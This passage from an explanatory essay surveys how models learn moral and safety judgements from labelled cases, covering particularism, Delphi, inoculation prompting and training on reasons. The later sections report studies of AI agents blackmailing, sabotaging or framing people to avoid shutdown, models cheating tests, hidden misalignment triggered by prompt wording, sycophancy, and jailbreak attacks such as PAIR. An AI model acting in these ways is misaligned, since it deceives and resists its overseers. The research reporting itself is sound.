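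In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) use a language model to suggest reasons for people's preferences and let people correct them. They observe that a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State may want small classes, but surely isn't choosing by alphabetical order. A standard preference model doesn't include this common-sense knowledge. The researchers therefore asked a language model for reasons someone might have for choosing each option, and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. They then fitted each person's preferences using only those dimensions.

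They tested this with about 900 people, who each made 20 choices about either moral dilemmas or films. The named dimensions predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. Much of this gain may not depend on the names, because ten unnamed dimensions chosen by a standard statistical method predicted film choices about as well and dilemma choices slightly less well.

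Some participants also saw what the model had inferred from each choice and could correct it. Letting them confirm or remove each inference improved accuracy by a further 4.5 points on dilemmas but not on films. Letting them adjust the strength of each inference added 2.3 points on dilemmas and 2.6 on films. These experiments tested people's choices of actions and films. The researchers also derived dimensions for language models' answers, but they didn't test with participants whether those dimensions improved predictions.

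People also preferred the corrected descriptions of their preferences in every condition, including the film condition where confirming or removing inferences did not improve accuracy. Labellers might therefore tell a developer that a reward model had understood what they meant by "helpful", even if it predicted their next choices no better than before.

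## Can moral words be learned from cases?

Developers hope that a labeller's reason for a verdict will also cover new cases. Some philosophers think no explanation could cover every new case for a moral word such as "kind" or "cruel", because no rule anyone could state matches how people use it. Others reply that if the cases followed no pattern, nobody could have learned the word from examples. The dispute affects what labelled cases can teach a model about "harmful", and philosophers on both sides have looked to neural networks for evidence.

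### Kindness without a rulebook

McDowell (1979) uses kindness as an example in *Virtue and Reason*. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sparing someone's feelings isn't always right. Suppose a pupil will be upset to lose a prize that another pupil has earned. A teacher who gave the prize to the upset pupil would wrong the one who earned it, so a kind person also has to notice when somebody's rights matter more.

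McDowell argues that nobody could turn this ability into a set of rules. However subtle the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong, even to the person who wrote them. That person need not have changed their mind, because the rules never fully captured what they thought.

Yet pupils do learn to be kind from only a few cases. A teacher tells or shows them what to do, talks about why, and they go on to new cases by themselves. McDowell argues that supposing they have worked out a hidden formula only makes their success harder to explain, since guessing the right formula from a few cases would be at least as remarkable as going on correctly without one. He thinks that even with "add 2", where there is a formula, a pupil still needs a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. People share this sense because they have a common nature and way of life, and a few cases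 can refine it. If he is right, the same few cases might not teach a learner that started out with a different sense of what is similar.

In 1981 McDowell raised a more radical possibility. An outsider might know every non-moral fact about a list of cruel acts, such as mocking a boy's stammer or hiding a prisoner's letters from home, without sharing the concerns that lead people to call them cruel. McDowell suggested that, however long the list was, this outsider might find no description that fit all cruel acts and no others, and so be unable to apply the word to new cases. "Causes suffering", for example, would also cover dentistry, and it would leave out a vicious trick that the victim never discovered. Philosophers call this idea "shapelessness".

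Väyrynen points out in *Shapelessness in Context* that McDowell gave no positive argument for the claim that the acts a moral word covers need not share a non-moral pattern. McDowell only answered an objection to it, which was that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, so there must be a non-moral pattern behind the moral one. He replied that this guarantees a non-moral difference between any cruel act and any act that isn't cruel, but doesn't guarantee that all cruel acts have something non-moral in common.

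Väyrynen also distinguishes shapelessness from complexity. If a pattern exists but is too complicated for anyone to put into words, the word still has a shape. He also argues that shapelessness is not special to moral words. Perhaps no purely physical description picks out all and only pains, but few people conclude that "pain" is unlearnable.

### Reasons that change sides

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who accepts shapelessness must also accept moral particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*. His main premise is that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and count for nothing, or against the act, in another. If an act is illegal, that is normally a reason not to do it, but it may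 be a reason to do it in protest against the law. Wiping the sweat from somebody's forehead is considerate, but that is no reason to do it for a torturer at work.

A defender of principles can try to build the exceptions into the rule: you should do what you promised unless it is immoral, someone forced you to promise, and so on. Dancy replies that your promise is a reason to act, while the fact that nobody forced you only allows the promise to be a reason and isn't a further one. He thinks the promise can count without a complete list of such conditions.

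The program in the earlier refusal-training example couldn't represent reasons of this kind. It added a fixed weight for each feature of a request, so considerateness would raise an act's score by the same amount even when the act helped a torturer. The program would need an additional weight for the combination of "considerate" and "helps a torturer". If every combination of features needed its own weight, a learner could infer nothing from the labelled cases about the combinations they left out.

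The example shows why people have asked how anyone could learn moral verdicts if Dancy is right, though he doesn't claim they are that disorderly.

### Must there be a pattern to learn?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with a simple case. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge that it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge that it was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we again judge that it was wrong.

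*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* argues that people learned "right" from a finite number of cases and now apply it to new ones in a way that isn't random, so they must have picked up something that the right acts have in common. Because moral features depend on other features, this common element must show up in the acts' non-moral features. Otherwise, a learner would have nothing to learn from. The paper treats this as a consequence of the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are, which *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) quotes as "predication supervenes on nature".

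The argument doesn't require every feature to count the same way each time. In the promise case the verdict changes twice, yet one short rule gives all three verdicts: do whatever costs the fewest lives, and keep your promises when lives aren't affected. So Dancy's variable reasons are compatible with a pattern, and even with a simple one. (This rule would also tell a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five, so it is another example of a rule that fits the labels and fails elsewhere.)

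Dancy thinks learning from experience raises the hardest of the objections about rationality that he discusses. His example is an adolescent who doesn't think tact matters, sees its importance on one occasion, and is more tactful afterwards. A defender of principles would say the adolescent has extracted a principle. Dancy says the adolescent has instead learned what to look out for. Having seen that tact mattered once, the adolescent can check whether it matters in a new case, without assuming that it must. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, notes that Dancy even lets principles serve as a "reminder" of the importance a feature can have.

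Dancy compares knowing a moral word with knowing the word "and". "And" joins two facts in some sentences but does something else in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". A competent speaker knows a range of uses and can handle new ones, although the uses may share no core meaning.

The comparison doesn't fully answer Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Checking whether tact matters works better than guessing only if something about the new case indicates the answer and earlier experience helps the adolescent recognise it. The earlier counting argument supports their position here. If verdicts on new cases had no connection with verdicts on old ones, every learner would get half of the new cases right on average. People do better than that, at least as measured by agreement with other people, so some connection exists.

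However, the pattern connecting the cases may be less useful than a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that particularists and generalists agree that an enormous table matching every possible situation with a verdict would not count as a principle. Most of its contents would be irrelevant, and it would explain nothing. A learner's success on most new cases also doesn't show that the pattern covers all of them.

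Part of the pattern may also lie in people's reactions. Jokes may have little in common except that people laugh at them. An outsider without a sense of humour could still get quite good at predicting which jokes people will find funny by studying audiences. Similarly, a model could learn a lot about "cruel" from text that records how people react to cruelty, without sharing their outlook or finding anything that the acts themselves have in common. McDowell's outsider has no such record, so a language model isn't quite the outsider he had in mind.

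In another argument described in the encyclopedia, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a wise person can judge a full range of unfamiliar situations, and that this is possible only if a finite number of considerations matter and affect one another in regular ways. Some critics answer that nobody is that wise, and that moral skill can cover a wide range of cases and still fail in utterly new ones. This reply defends particularism, but it doesn't reassure a developer, who needs the labels to work on requests unlike any in the training data.

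### Prototypes and small networks

When Jackson, Pettit and Smith challenged Dancy to explain how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, he suggested that neural networks might provide the explanation. A network is given labelled cases and a procedure for adjusting its weights, but no moral rules.

Paul Churchland had been developing a similar idea since the late 1980s. When a network processes a case, the activity levels of its units can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Training moves the points so that cases with the same label tend to lie together. The middle of each cluster is a prototype, and the network classifies a new case by the nearest prototype. Churchland held that children learn what counts as unfair or as a lie by forming prototypes in this way. On his view, some moral disagreements are about which prototype a case belongs with. People who disagree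 about abortion, for example, may differ over whether an early fetus is close enough to the prototype of a person.

*Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996) used research on such networks to argue for a position between the two extremes, that moral knowledge is general but doesn't consist of exceptionless rules. Guarini later trained a network on moral cases and examined what it had learned. In each case, Jack killed Jill or allowed her to die, or Jill did the same to Jack. The cases combined these acts with six motives, such as revenge, and eight consequences, such as saving many innocent lives. The network took in each case one phrase at a time and classified it as permissible or impermissible. In the most recent version, Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

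Some of the cases resembled a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson. Kidnappers connect you to a famous violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months, and he will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compared this with pregnancy after rape. Some people object that abortion is killing, while disconnecting the violinist is only letting him die. Guarini's training set was consistent with this objection, with four cases of killing to escape an imposed burden labelled impermissible and four of letting someone die for the same reason labelled permissible. The network assigned the corresponding label in all 33 new cases of each kind.

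Guarini then looked at the 24 units in the network's middle layer, using a statistical measure of distance that accounts for each cluster's spread. By this measure, one case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classified it as impermissible. So whether a network appears to judge by the nearest prototype depends on which layer one examines and how one measures distance.

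He also tested the features separately. "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, was classified as impermissible. When he replaced the act with a meaningless placeholder, escaping a burden was classified as permissible. He concluded that each feature always pushes the verdict in the same direction, though with varying strength, and that the combination isn't an indivisible whole. This counts against Dancy's suggestion, as Guarini had already argued in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, because a consistent direction is a kind of principle. He allows that the principle's conditions may be "unsurveyable", meaning too long for anyone to use in reasoning.

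Dancy could reply that the network found principles because Guarini built them into the cases. Guarini chose phrases such as "freedom from an imposed burden" to describe them, so he had already used his own moral outlook to decide what was relevant. His labels could also reflect an assumption that each feature always counts in the same direction. Still, the experiment shows that a network can learn a distinction between killing and letting die from a handful of cases and extend it to new ones, when the descriptions contain little else.

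### ETHICS and Delphi

In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Each example about everyday morality described what somebody did, and the label recorded whether the act was clearly wrong. The researchers left out cases on which their labellers disagreed, so the dataset avoided most of the disputes that make moral words difficult.

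The researchers fine-tuned several language models on the examples. On everyday morality, RoBERTa-large correctly judged 90.4% of the ordinary test cases but only 63.4% of a harder set, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers had selected the harder cases because other models tended to get them wrong, so the lower score exaggerates the problem. But that score still suggests that the model had partly relied on clues that merely accompanied the right label.

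The sections on justice and duty were stricter, because they grouped closely related sentences and a model got credit only if it judged every sentence in a group correctly. The sentences in a group work like near misses, since a model that reacts to their general topic will judge them all alike and get no credit. The best model got 59.9% of the ordinary groups right on justice and 64.1% on duty, but only 38.2% and 37.2% of the harder groups.

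In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgements compiled from several existing datasets, including part of ETHICS. Human reviewers accepted 92.1% of its answers. GPT-3, given no examples, scored 52.3% on the same task.

Delphi handled some of the changes of context that interest Dancy. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. It also classified exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong, so it hadn't simply learned to classify anything that saves a child as acceptable. But when the researchers opened Delphi to the public, users found that it classified committing genocide "if it makes everybody happy" as acceptable. People rarely ask labellers about genocide that makes everybody happy, so few of the 1.7 million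 judgements could have shown the model that a happy outcome doesn't excuse every act.

Moral judgement learned from cases can be fragile. Classifiers trained on *Moral Stories*, one of the datasets that went into Delphi, were 99.8% accurate on ordinary cases. Their accuracy fell to as low as 51% when changes of as little as three to five words altered what happened and therefore the right label. It fell to 77% when the wording hinted at a particular label, but was still 98.8% when the classifiers were given a misleading social norm along with the case.

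The journal version of the Delphi work, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, describes the system more modestly as predicting the moral judgements of people in the United States. It acknowledges that Delphi has pervasive biases and limited awareness of other cultures. The researchers also argue for combining judgements about cases with general principles, an approach they trace to the philosopher John Rawls.

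These results partly support Jackson, Pettit and Smith. A network could be right about nine in ten unseen cases only if short descriptions of everyday acts contained a good deal of pattern. But the results don't refute shapelessness, because the descriptions were full of words such as "betray" and "steal", which already carry a moral judgement, and because the models had already learned from what people had written about right and wrong. If a network agreed with people about whether any given act was cruel, its weights would be a finite formula for the word, which would refute the idea that no formula exists. A defender of shapelessness could still deny that those billions of numbers describe a real similarity between cruel acts.

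### Moral judgement in later models

Later assistants have learned from far more varied examples than Delphi, and they usually give reasons for their verdicts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov et al., 2025) compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. Besides verdicts, it scored skills such as identifying the morally relevant features of a case and noticing when important information was missing.

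The models generally did better than people without training in philosophy on the kind of short moral story normally used in research. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than those people. Standard stories mention little that doesn't matter, so their writers have already selected most of the relevant facts. McDowell thought this selection was central to moral judgment. On his account, a virtuous person who skips a party to comfort a friend differs from others mainly in seeing the friend's trouble as the important fact about the evening.

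Models also remained sensitive to rewording. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) asked about the same dilemmas in two ways, so that "yes" meant acting in one version and not acting in the other. Most of the models were biased towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. The people in the study didn't show this bias, and they preferred inaction less strongly than the models did. The researchers suspect that both tendencies come from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, since human text alone seems unlikely to produce them.

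In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg found that models' choices between two options could depend on whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models' moral preferences match people's could not be upheld.

The models in these three studies are all more than a year old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But if any model's verdicts on moral cases change when the options are renamed, it has no single learned use of "wrong" for those cases. A test with only one wording will miss this, so a high score on such a test doesn't rule it out.

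### Cases nobody has decided

As in the example of the knocked-over chess pieces, a case may have no right label until somebody decides. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with an imagined rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but Hart argued that the word "vehicle" and the rule-makers' intentions may both leave open whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars.

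Hart called this "open texture", a term he took from Friedrich Waismann, who had applied it to ordinary words. Waismann imagined an animal that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size. We have no rule for whether to call it a cat, because we never expected to need one. Hart thought the park rule was unsettled in its aim as well as its wording. Those who made it wanted peace and quiet, but they may never have considered whether they would give up some of it to let children play with electric toy cars. When the question comes up, somebody has to choose between the quiet and the children's play, and that choice makes the original aim more definite.

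Lon Fuller objected that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. If veterans wanted to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, it would be unclear whether the ban on vehicles applied, although a truck is certainly a vehicle. This objection challenges Hart's account of clear cases but not his point about undecided ones. It may even extend that point, since an apparently clear case can become doubtful in odd enough circumstances.

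"Harmful" has the same open texture. Suppose a developer labelled its examples before anyone had asked a model to imitate a dead parent, and a grieving user now asks for this. The developer may find that it has no view on whether the request is harmful. If so, a model can call it harmful or harmless without departing from the intended use, because there isn't one yet for this case. If the developer then labels the request "harmless", that label helps to create the intended use, and a hurried labeller's guess could do the same by accident.

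McDowell would warn against applying this too widely. When two people argue about a hard case and neither can persuade the other, one of them may be failing to see something, and a better description of the case can sometimes bring it out. So persistent disagreement between labellers doesn't by itself show that a case has no right answer and that someone simply has to decide. A developer may learn more by giving labellers time to discuss the case than by counting their votes, though sometimes the discussion will end without agreement.

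W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that disagreement over how to use some concepts is normal. His examples of these "essentially contested concepts" include democracy, art and social justice. Each names something people value, with several parts that they can rank differently. The people who disagree still accept a common exemplar, a case or tradition that they all see themselves as continuing. For Gallie, this shared exemplar distinguishes their dispute from a confusion between two meanings of a word. He also thought the dispute can be worthwhile, because each side may develop what was good in the exemplar further than it would have without rivals.

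If Gallie is right, examples that everyone agrees on can't settle what these words cover, however many there are. Most people would call it fair to divide a cake equally between two children who are equally hungry and did nothing to earn it. That verdict fits rules based on equality, on need and on effort, so adding similar cases wouldn't help choose between them. People who favour different rules would disagree about a case that separates the rules, such as a hungry child who didn't help with the baking. A developer who uses the majority's label for such a case takes a side in the dispute.

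A model could instead describe the disagreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro could often predict that people would disagree about a case even when its own answers hardly varied. When a word is contested, that prediction may be more useful to a user than the model's own verdict. But an assistant still has to decide whether to help with a request, and describing a disagreement about harm doesn't settle that.

### Starting from values

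Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, base a practical proposal on Wittgenstein's remarks on rules. Their "interpretation problem" applies his point to machines, which may interpret a rule or goal in a valid way that we would never approve of. For example, a machine told to make people happy might paralyse their faces into a grin, because happy people smile.

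Badea and Artus illustrate the problem with American football. Players once invented a "flying wedge", in which the team linked arms in a V around the ball carrier and charged. No rule forbade it, and it worked. But it was dangerous and dull, and it rewarded brute strength over skill, so the authorities banned it, even though the rules had never mentioned skill or artistry. Badea and Artus think people use values like these, from outside the rules, to interpret the rules. They add that people may not know they hold a value until something threatens it, so nobody could have written down all the relevant values beforehand. Hart's point about the park is similar, but he thinks a new case forces people to make up their minds, whereas Badea and Artus think it may reveal something people already cared about.

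Badea and Artus therefore propose building machines around values such as honesty, which would take priority over practical goals. In their approach, called "Show, not Tell", developers would give the machine the goal of becoming a certain kind of character, examine how it behaves and why, and correct it repeatedly. A few values could start from fixed definitions, such as the legal definition of property. The others would stay deliberately vague, since many different acts can be honest and the machine needs freedom to choose among them. Badea and Artus also recommend giving a machine only as much power to affect the world as its moral reasoning can handle, because a more powerful machine does more damage when it misinterprets something.

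Badea and Artus's paper contains no experiment, and the argument that leads them to use values also applies to the values themselves. A machine that learns the word "honesty" through demonstrations and corrections has seen a finite number of cases, so it might learn to avoid false statements and still mislead people with true ones. Badea and Artus concede that any program needs some explicit representation, and they hope to gain precision by ranking the values. But ranking honesty above kindness doesn't determine whether a tactful silence is dishonest.

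Their more original suggestion for avoiding this is to use "relational values". A machine would aim to be trusted by a particular person, whose opinion would measure its success. It would not need a definition of honesty, and the person could respond to cases that no one had foreseen, as the football authorities did. The weakness is that people can trust a machine that doesn't deserve it. As with sycophancy, a machine that aimed at trust would have an incentive to agree with people's mistakes whenever they couldn't tell that it was wrong.

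## Does it help to add reasons or written rules to the examples?

Developers can also add words to their examples, and a single sentence can determine which of two traits a model learns. Daniel Tan and colleagues showed this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals, even when it replied to ordinary conversational requests.

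The researchers then put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training question and left the answers unchanged. When they removed the sentence after training, the model replied in English, often in capitals. When the added sentence was "You always capitalize your responses," the model replied in Spanish and almost never used capitals. Each time, the model did not learn the trait named in the sentence. No example in the data had one trait without the other, so the labels alone could not have separated them.

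The method also worked when the two traits came from different examples. When half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, putting the Spanish sentence before the Spanish half was enough to make the model reply in French.

### Why naming a trait can stop a model from learning it

Tan and colleagues think the sentence works by making the trait less surprising. Fine-tuning changes the weights more when the model gives the training answer a low probability. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of replying in Spanish and, independently, a 1% chance of using capitals. Each trait then contributes −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. If the added sentence raises the chance of Spanish to 99%, Spanish contributes only 0.01, and making the model more inclined to use it would barely reduce the loss. Capitals still contribute 4.6, so training mainly makes the model more likely to use capitals.

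Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put this in a more general form. They treat the ideal result of preference training as the original probability of an answer multiplied by one factor for each trait that the training rewards. With the Spanish example, this would be

new probability ∝ original probability × Spanish factor × capitals factor

If the added sentence already raises the probability of Spanish answers by the Spanish factor, the weights only have to supply the capitals factor. The formula assumes that the traits are independent, but real traits such as length and helpfulness are not. In a test, the researchers altered 5% of a Llama model's training data to teach traits such as overconfidence and excessive formality. Inoculation prompting and other methods based on the same idea substantially reduced these traits.

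The content of the sentence matters, as this explanation predicts. To stop a model trained on insecure code from misbehaving more broadly, the sentence had to describe the unwanted behaviour. A similar sentence saying only that users often ask for code did not help. Tan and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as the sentence about Spanish. This method worked less well with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals.

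The second *Inoculation Prompting*, by Nevan Wichers and colleagues, measured how strongly various sentences brought out an unwanted behaviour before training. In four tests, the sentences that brought it out more strongly usually made better inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, the researchers trained a Qwen base model on programs that cheated by passing only the test shown in the question. The sentences reduced the cheating the model learned, even though none had made it cheat before training. They may have made cheating slightly more probable without making it appear in the model's answers. If they didn't, reduced surprise cannot be the whole explanation.

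### What inoculation can prevent

Wichers and colleagues also used the method against a misleading feature. They trained a Llama model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored lower. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Naming a different feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

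This could save a developer from collecting near misses, such as unfavourable reviews that mention ambiance. But either way, the developer must first know which feature is misleading.

A vaguer sentence can sometimes be enough. Tan and colleagues found that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. One dataset contained insecure code, another contained cheating, and the third contained only unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The third dataset was harmless, but training on it without the added sentence had still made the model somewhat misaligned. The researchers suggest that the model associated such answers with malice, and that the added sentence accounted for the malice, so the model's general character did not have to change.

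### The behaviour can come back

An inoculated model may still have learned the unwanted behaviour and tied it to the added sentence. Dubiński and colleagues tested models that had learned from insecure code, obvious lies or answers in the persona of Hitler. Inoculation prevented misaligned answers to the usual questions, but the misalignment returned when a prompt contained the inoculation sentence or one of similar form, even one with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues likewise found that "You write secure code", which a user would write to make the model safer, could bring out misalignment in a model trained on insecure code.

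The problem shrank but did not disappear when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models, as Dubiński and colleagues note. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible remedy, which is to put the inoculation sentence back into the prompt and train the model to give the answers it would have given without the sentence.

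O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid accidental triggers by using an invented token that no ordinary user would type. They trained a model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly when this token is present, then fine-tuned it on reckless advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave reckless advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. But ordinary inoculation prompting reduced reckless advice further. Prompts that resembled the training prompts also brought back some misbehaviour even without the token, and the method did not work reliably on a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

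Small changes in wording can matter too. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user's solution to a problem was always right, which taught the model to agree with users. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this tendency, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond", a change a person would hardly notice, made the sentence much less effective.

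### Stating the rule when the examples fit two

With inoculation, a developer names the trait they don't want. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the developer instead states the rule the model should learn. Their test, AmbiMath, has 200 training examples, each with two numbers and an answer halfway between them, such as 13 and 17 with the answer 15. The rules "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit all 200 examples, but for 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

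The researchers wrote a statement saying whether the answer should come from the first number or the second. The statement did not mention the arithmetic, so the model still had to learn that from the examples. The first number was always in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the researchers could also tell the model to use "the Chinese" or "the English" number. They removed the statement before testing. The table shows how often a Llama model with eight billion weights gave the intended answer.

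| Training method | First number | Second number | Chinese number | English number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples alone | 65.3% | 34.7% | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Right statement before each example | 54.2% | 51.6% | 56.3% | 36.8% |
| Right and wrong statements in one instruction | 77.9% | 77.4% | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| Contrast between right and wrong statements | 96.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.4% |

Putting the right statement before each example worked badly, and even lowered accuracy when the model was supposed to use the first number. A possible explanation from research on inoculation is that the weights need to change less if the statement already makes the intended answer likely, and the model may follow the rule only when the statement is present. Consistent with this, putting the statement back during testing raised accuracy from 54.2% to 76.0% for the first number and from 51.6% to 81.1%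 for the second. But this can't fully explain the results, because even with the statement removed, the model did better on the second number than it had with examples alone.

The last method in the table reduces the quantity

loss on examples + λ × (loss after right statement − γ × loss after wrong statement)

where λ and γ set the strength of the added terms. The minus sign makes the model less likely to answer 15 when the prompt tells it to use the wrong number. This is odd at first sight, because 15 is also the right answer under the wrong rule. The penalty teaches the model to connect the training answers with one rule and not the other, which the examples could not do. When the researchers reversed the sign and rewarded 15 after both statements, accuracy fell in every condition, and to about 60% for the first number.

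So a written statement can settle a choice that the examples leave open, but only if the training uses it well. The result doesn't depend on one exact wording. Three rewritten versions of the statements gave average accuracies between 89.9% and 95.3%, compared with 97.6% for the original.

### Explanations that didn't help

In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, explaining each answer separately worked less well than giving examples alone. They used a harder version of AmbiMath, in which 2a + 5 and 3b − 2 both gave the training answer. (For example, if a is 4 and b is 5, both give 13.) They showed a language model each training answer and had it write an explanation. A model trained on these explanations never used the intended rule on the test cases, compared with 10.5% of the time after training on examples alone and 61.6% with the contrast method.

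The result was similar for comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. A strong language model received the rule and the comment, but not the label, and wrote an explanation and a verdict. Even with three attempts, its verdict matched the human label for only 79.9% of the comments. A Llama model trained on the successful explanations scored 0.70, on a scale that has a maximum of 1 and weights toxic and harmless comments equally. Training on examples without explanations gave 0.76, and the contrast method gave 0.86.

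The toxicity experiment also suggests that some of the contrast method's improvement may come from the extra training signal and not from the rule in the statement. With a ten-word statement that insulting or attacking people is toxic, the model scored 0.85. A much longer statement limited toxicity to stereotypes about groups and included an instruction to mark everything else as harmless. Although this contradicted many of the labels, the model still scored 0.83, better than with examples alone.

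### Teaching Claude why

Explanations appear to have helped much more in Anthropic's safety training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model acts as an agent and discovers that it could advance its goal or avoid being shut down by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

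The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Although these closely resembled the test, misconduct fell only to 15%. They then produced new answers by instructing a model to think about things like honesty, accepted norms and its own uncertainty. They again kept only the answers that avoided misconduct, and removed the instructions before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. In one, the assistant considered altering performance data, but explained that this would falsify records and that it should instead object openly to the unfair measure. Training on the best set of these answers reduced misconduct to about 3%, and increasing the training data to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

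A quite different dataset worked equally well with only 3 million tokens. In its examples, a user faced the dilemma and asked the assistant for advice, for instance about settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. The assistant never had to decide whether to misbehave. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader assessment of misconduct than models trained on the near-copies of the test.

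One explanation is that too many rules fit the first set of answers. A model could match them by learning to avoid blackmail in stories about companies, or by learning to recognise a test. Fewer of these rules fit an answer that says why blackmail would be wrong, and advice about a copyright dispute doesn't involve blackmail at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of the danger of training on near-copies of the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies.

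However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. Besides changing whether the assistant explained itself, the temporary instructions required it to be honest, to follow established rules or to leave important decisions to people, which may have made its answers more cautious and better written. The researchers got similar results when they compared datasets of equal size, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. But they did not compare good reasons with bad or irrelevant ones attached to the same decisions.

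In the final step of producing the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, barely below where it started. The unrevised answers were already advice about ethical dilemmas, written under an instruction to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained reasons too. If so, including reasons was not enough. The revised answers may have worked better because of better reasons, a different tone or different advice.

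Anthropic also developed the training, the tests and the models, and Claude wrote much of the data. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that other companies might get different results. An outside group could learn more by varying the reasons while keeping the decisions and style fixed, and by testing the models on dilemmas Anthropic had not seen.

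### Training on the text of the rules

A developer can also teach a model the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, argues that learning from labels forces a model to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples", and that this takes a lot of data and produces poor boundaries between what a model should and shouldn't do. Their method, which OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models, teaches a model the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

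The researchers start with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. They put the relevant policy in its prompt with a user's request, and have it reason about the policy and write an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out poor results. The researchers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the first model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy when it isn't in the prompt. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from a model that can read the policy.

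OpenAI contrasts this with constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method in which written principles helped produce the labels but the trained model saw only the labels. In OpenAI's method, the reasoning in the training examples also conveys the principle behind each label. The company reported that its o1 model resisted attempts to get around its safety training better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models, and also did well at answering the safe questions in XSTest. But o1 differed from those models in many ways, including its ability to reason at length, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policies contributed.

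Other researchers have tried the approach on open models. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that training models to reason from guidelines made them more resistant to unfamiliar attacks. Earlier work had kept its policies private, but *STAR-1* (2025) provides a set that anyone can use, with one policy for each of eight kinds of risk. Each policy states an objective and some rules for responding.

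Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They fine-tuned models on the same 500 harmful requests, paired with one of three types of answer: bare refusals, reasoning from detailed rules, or reasoning from a few short rules with illustrative cases. They then attacked the models with PAIR, which keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies, and with a second method that misrepresents the purpose of the request. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

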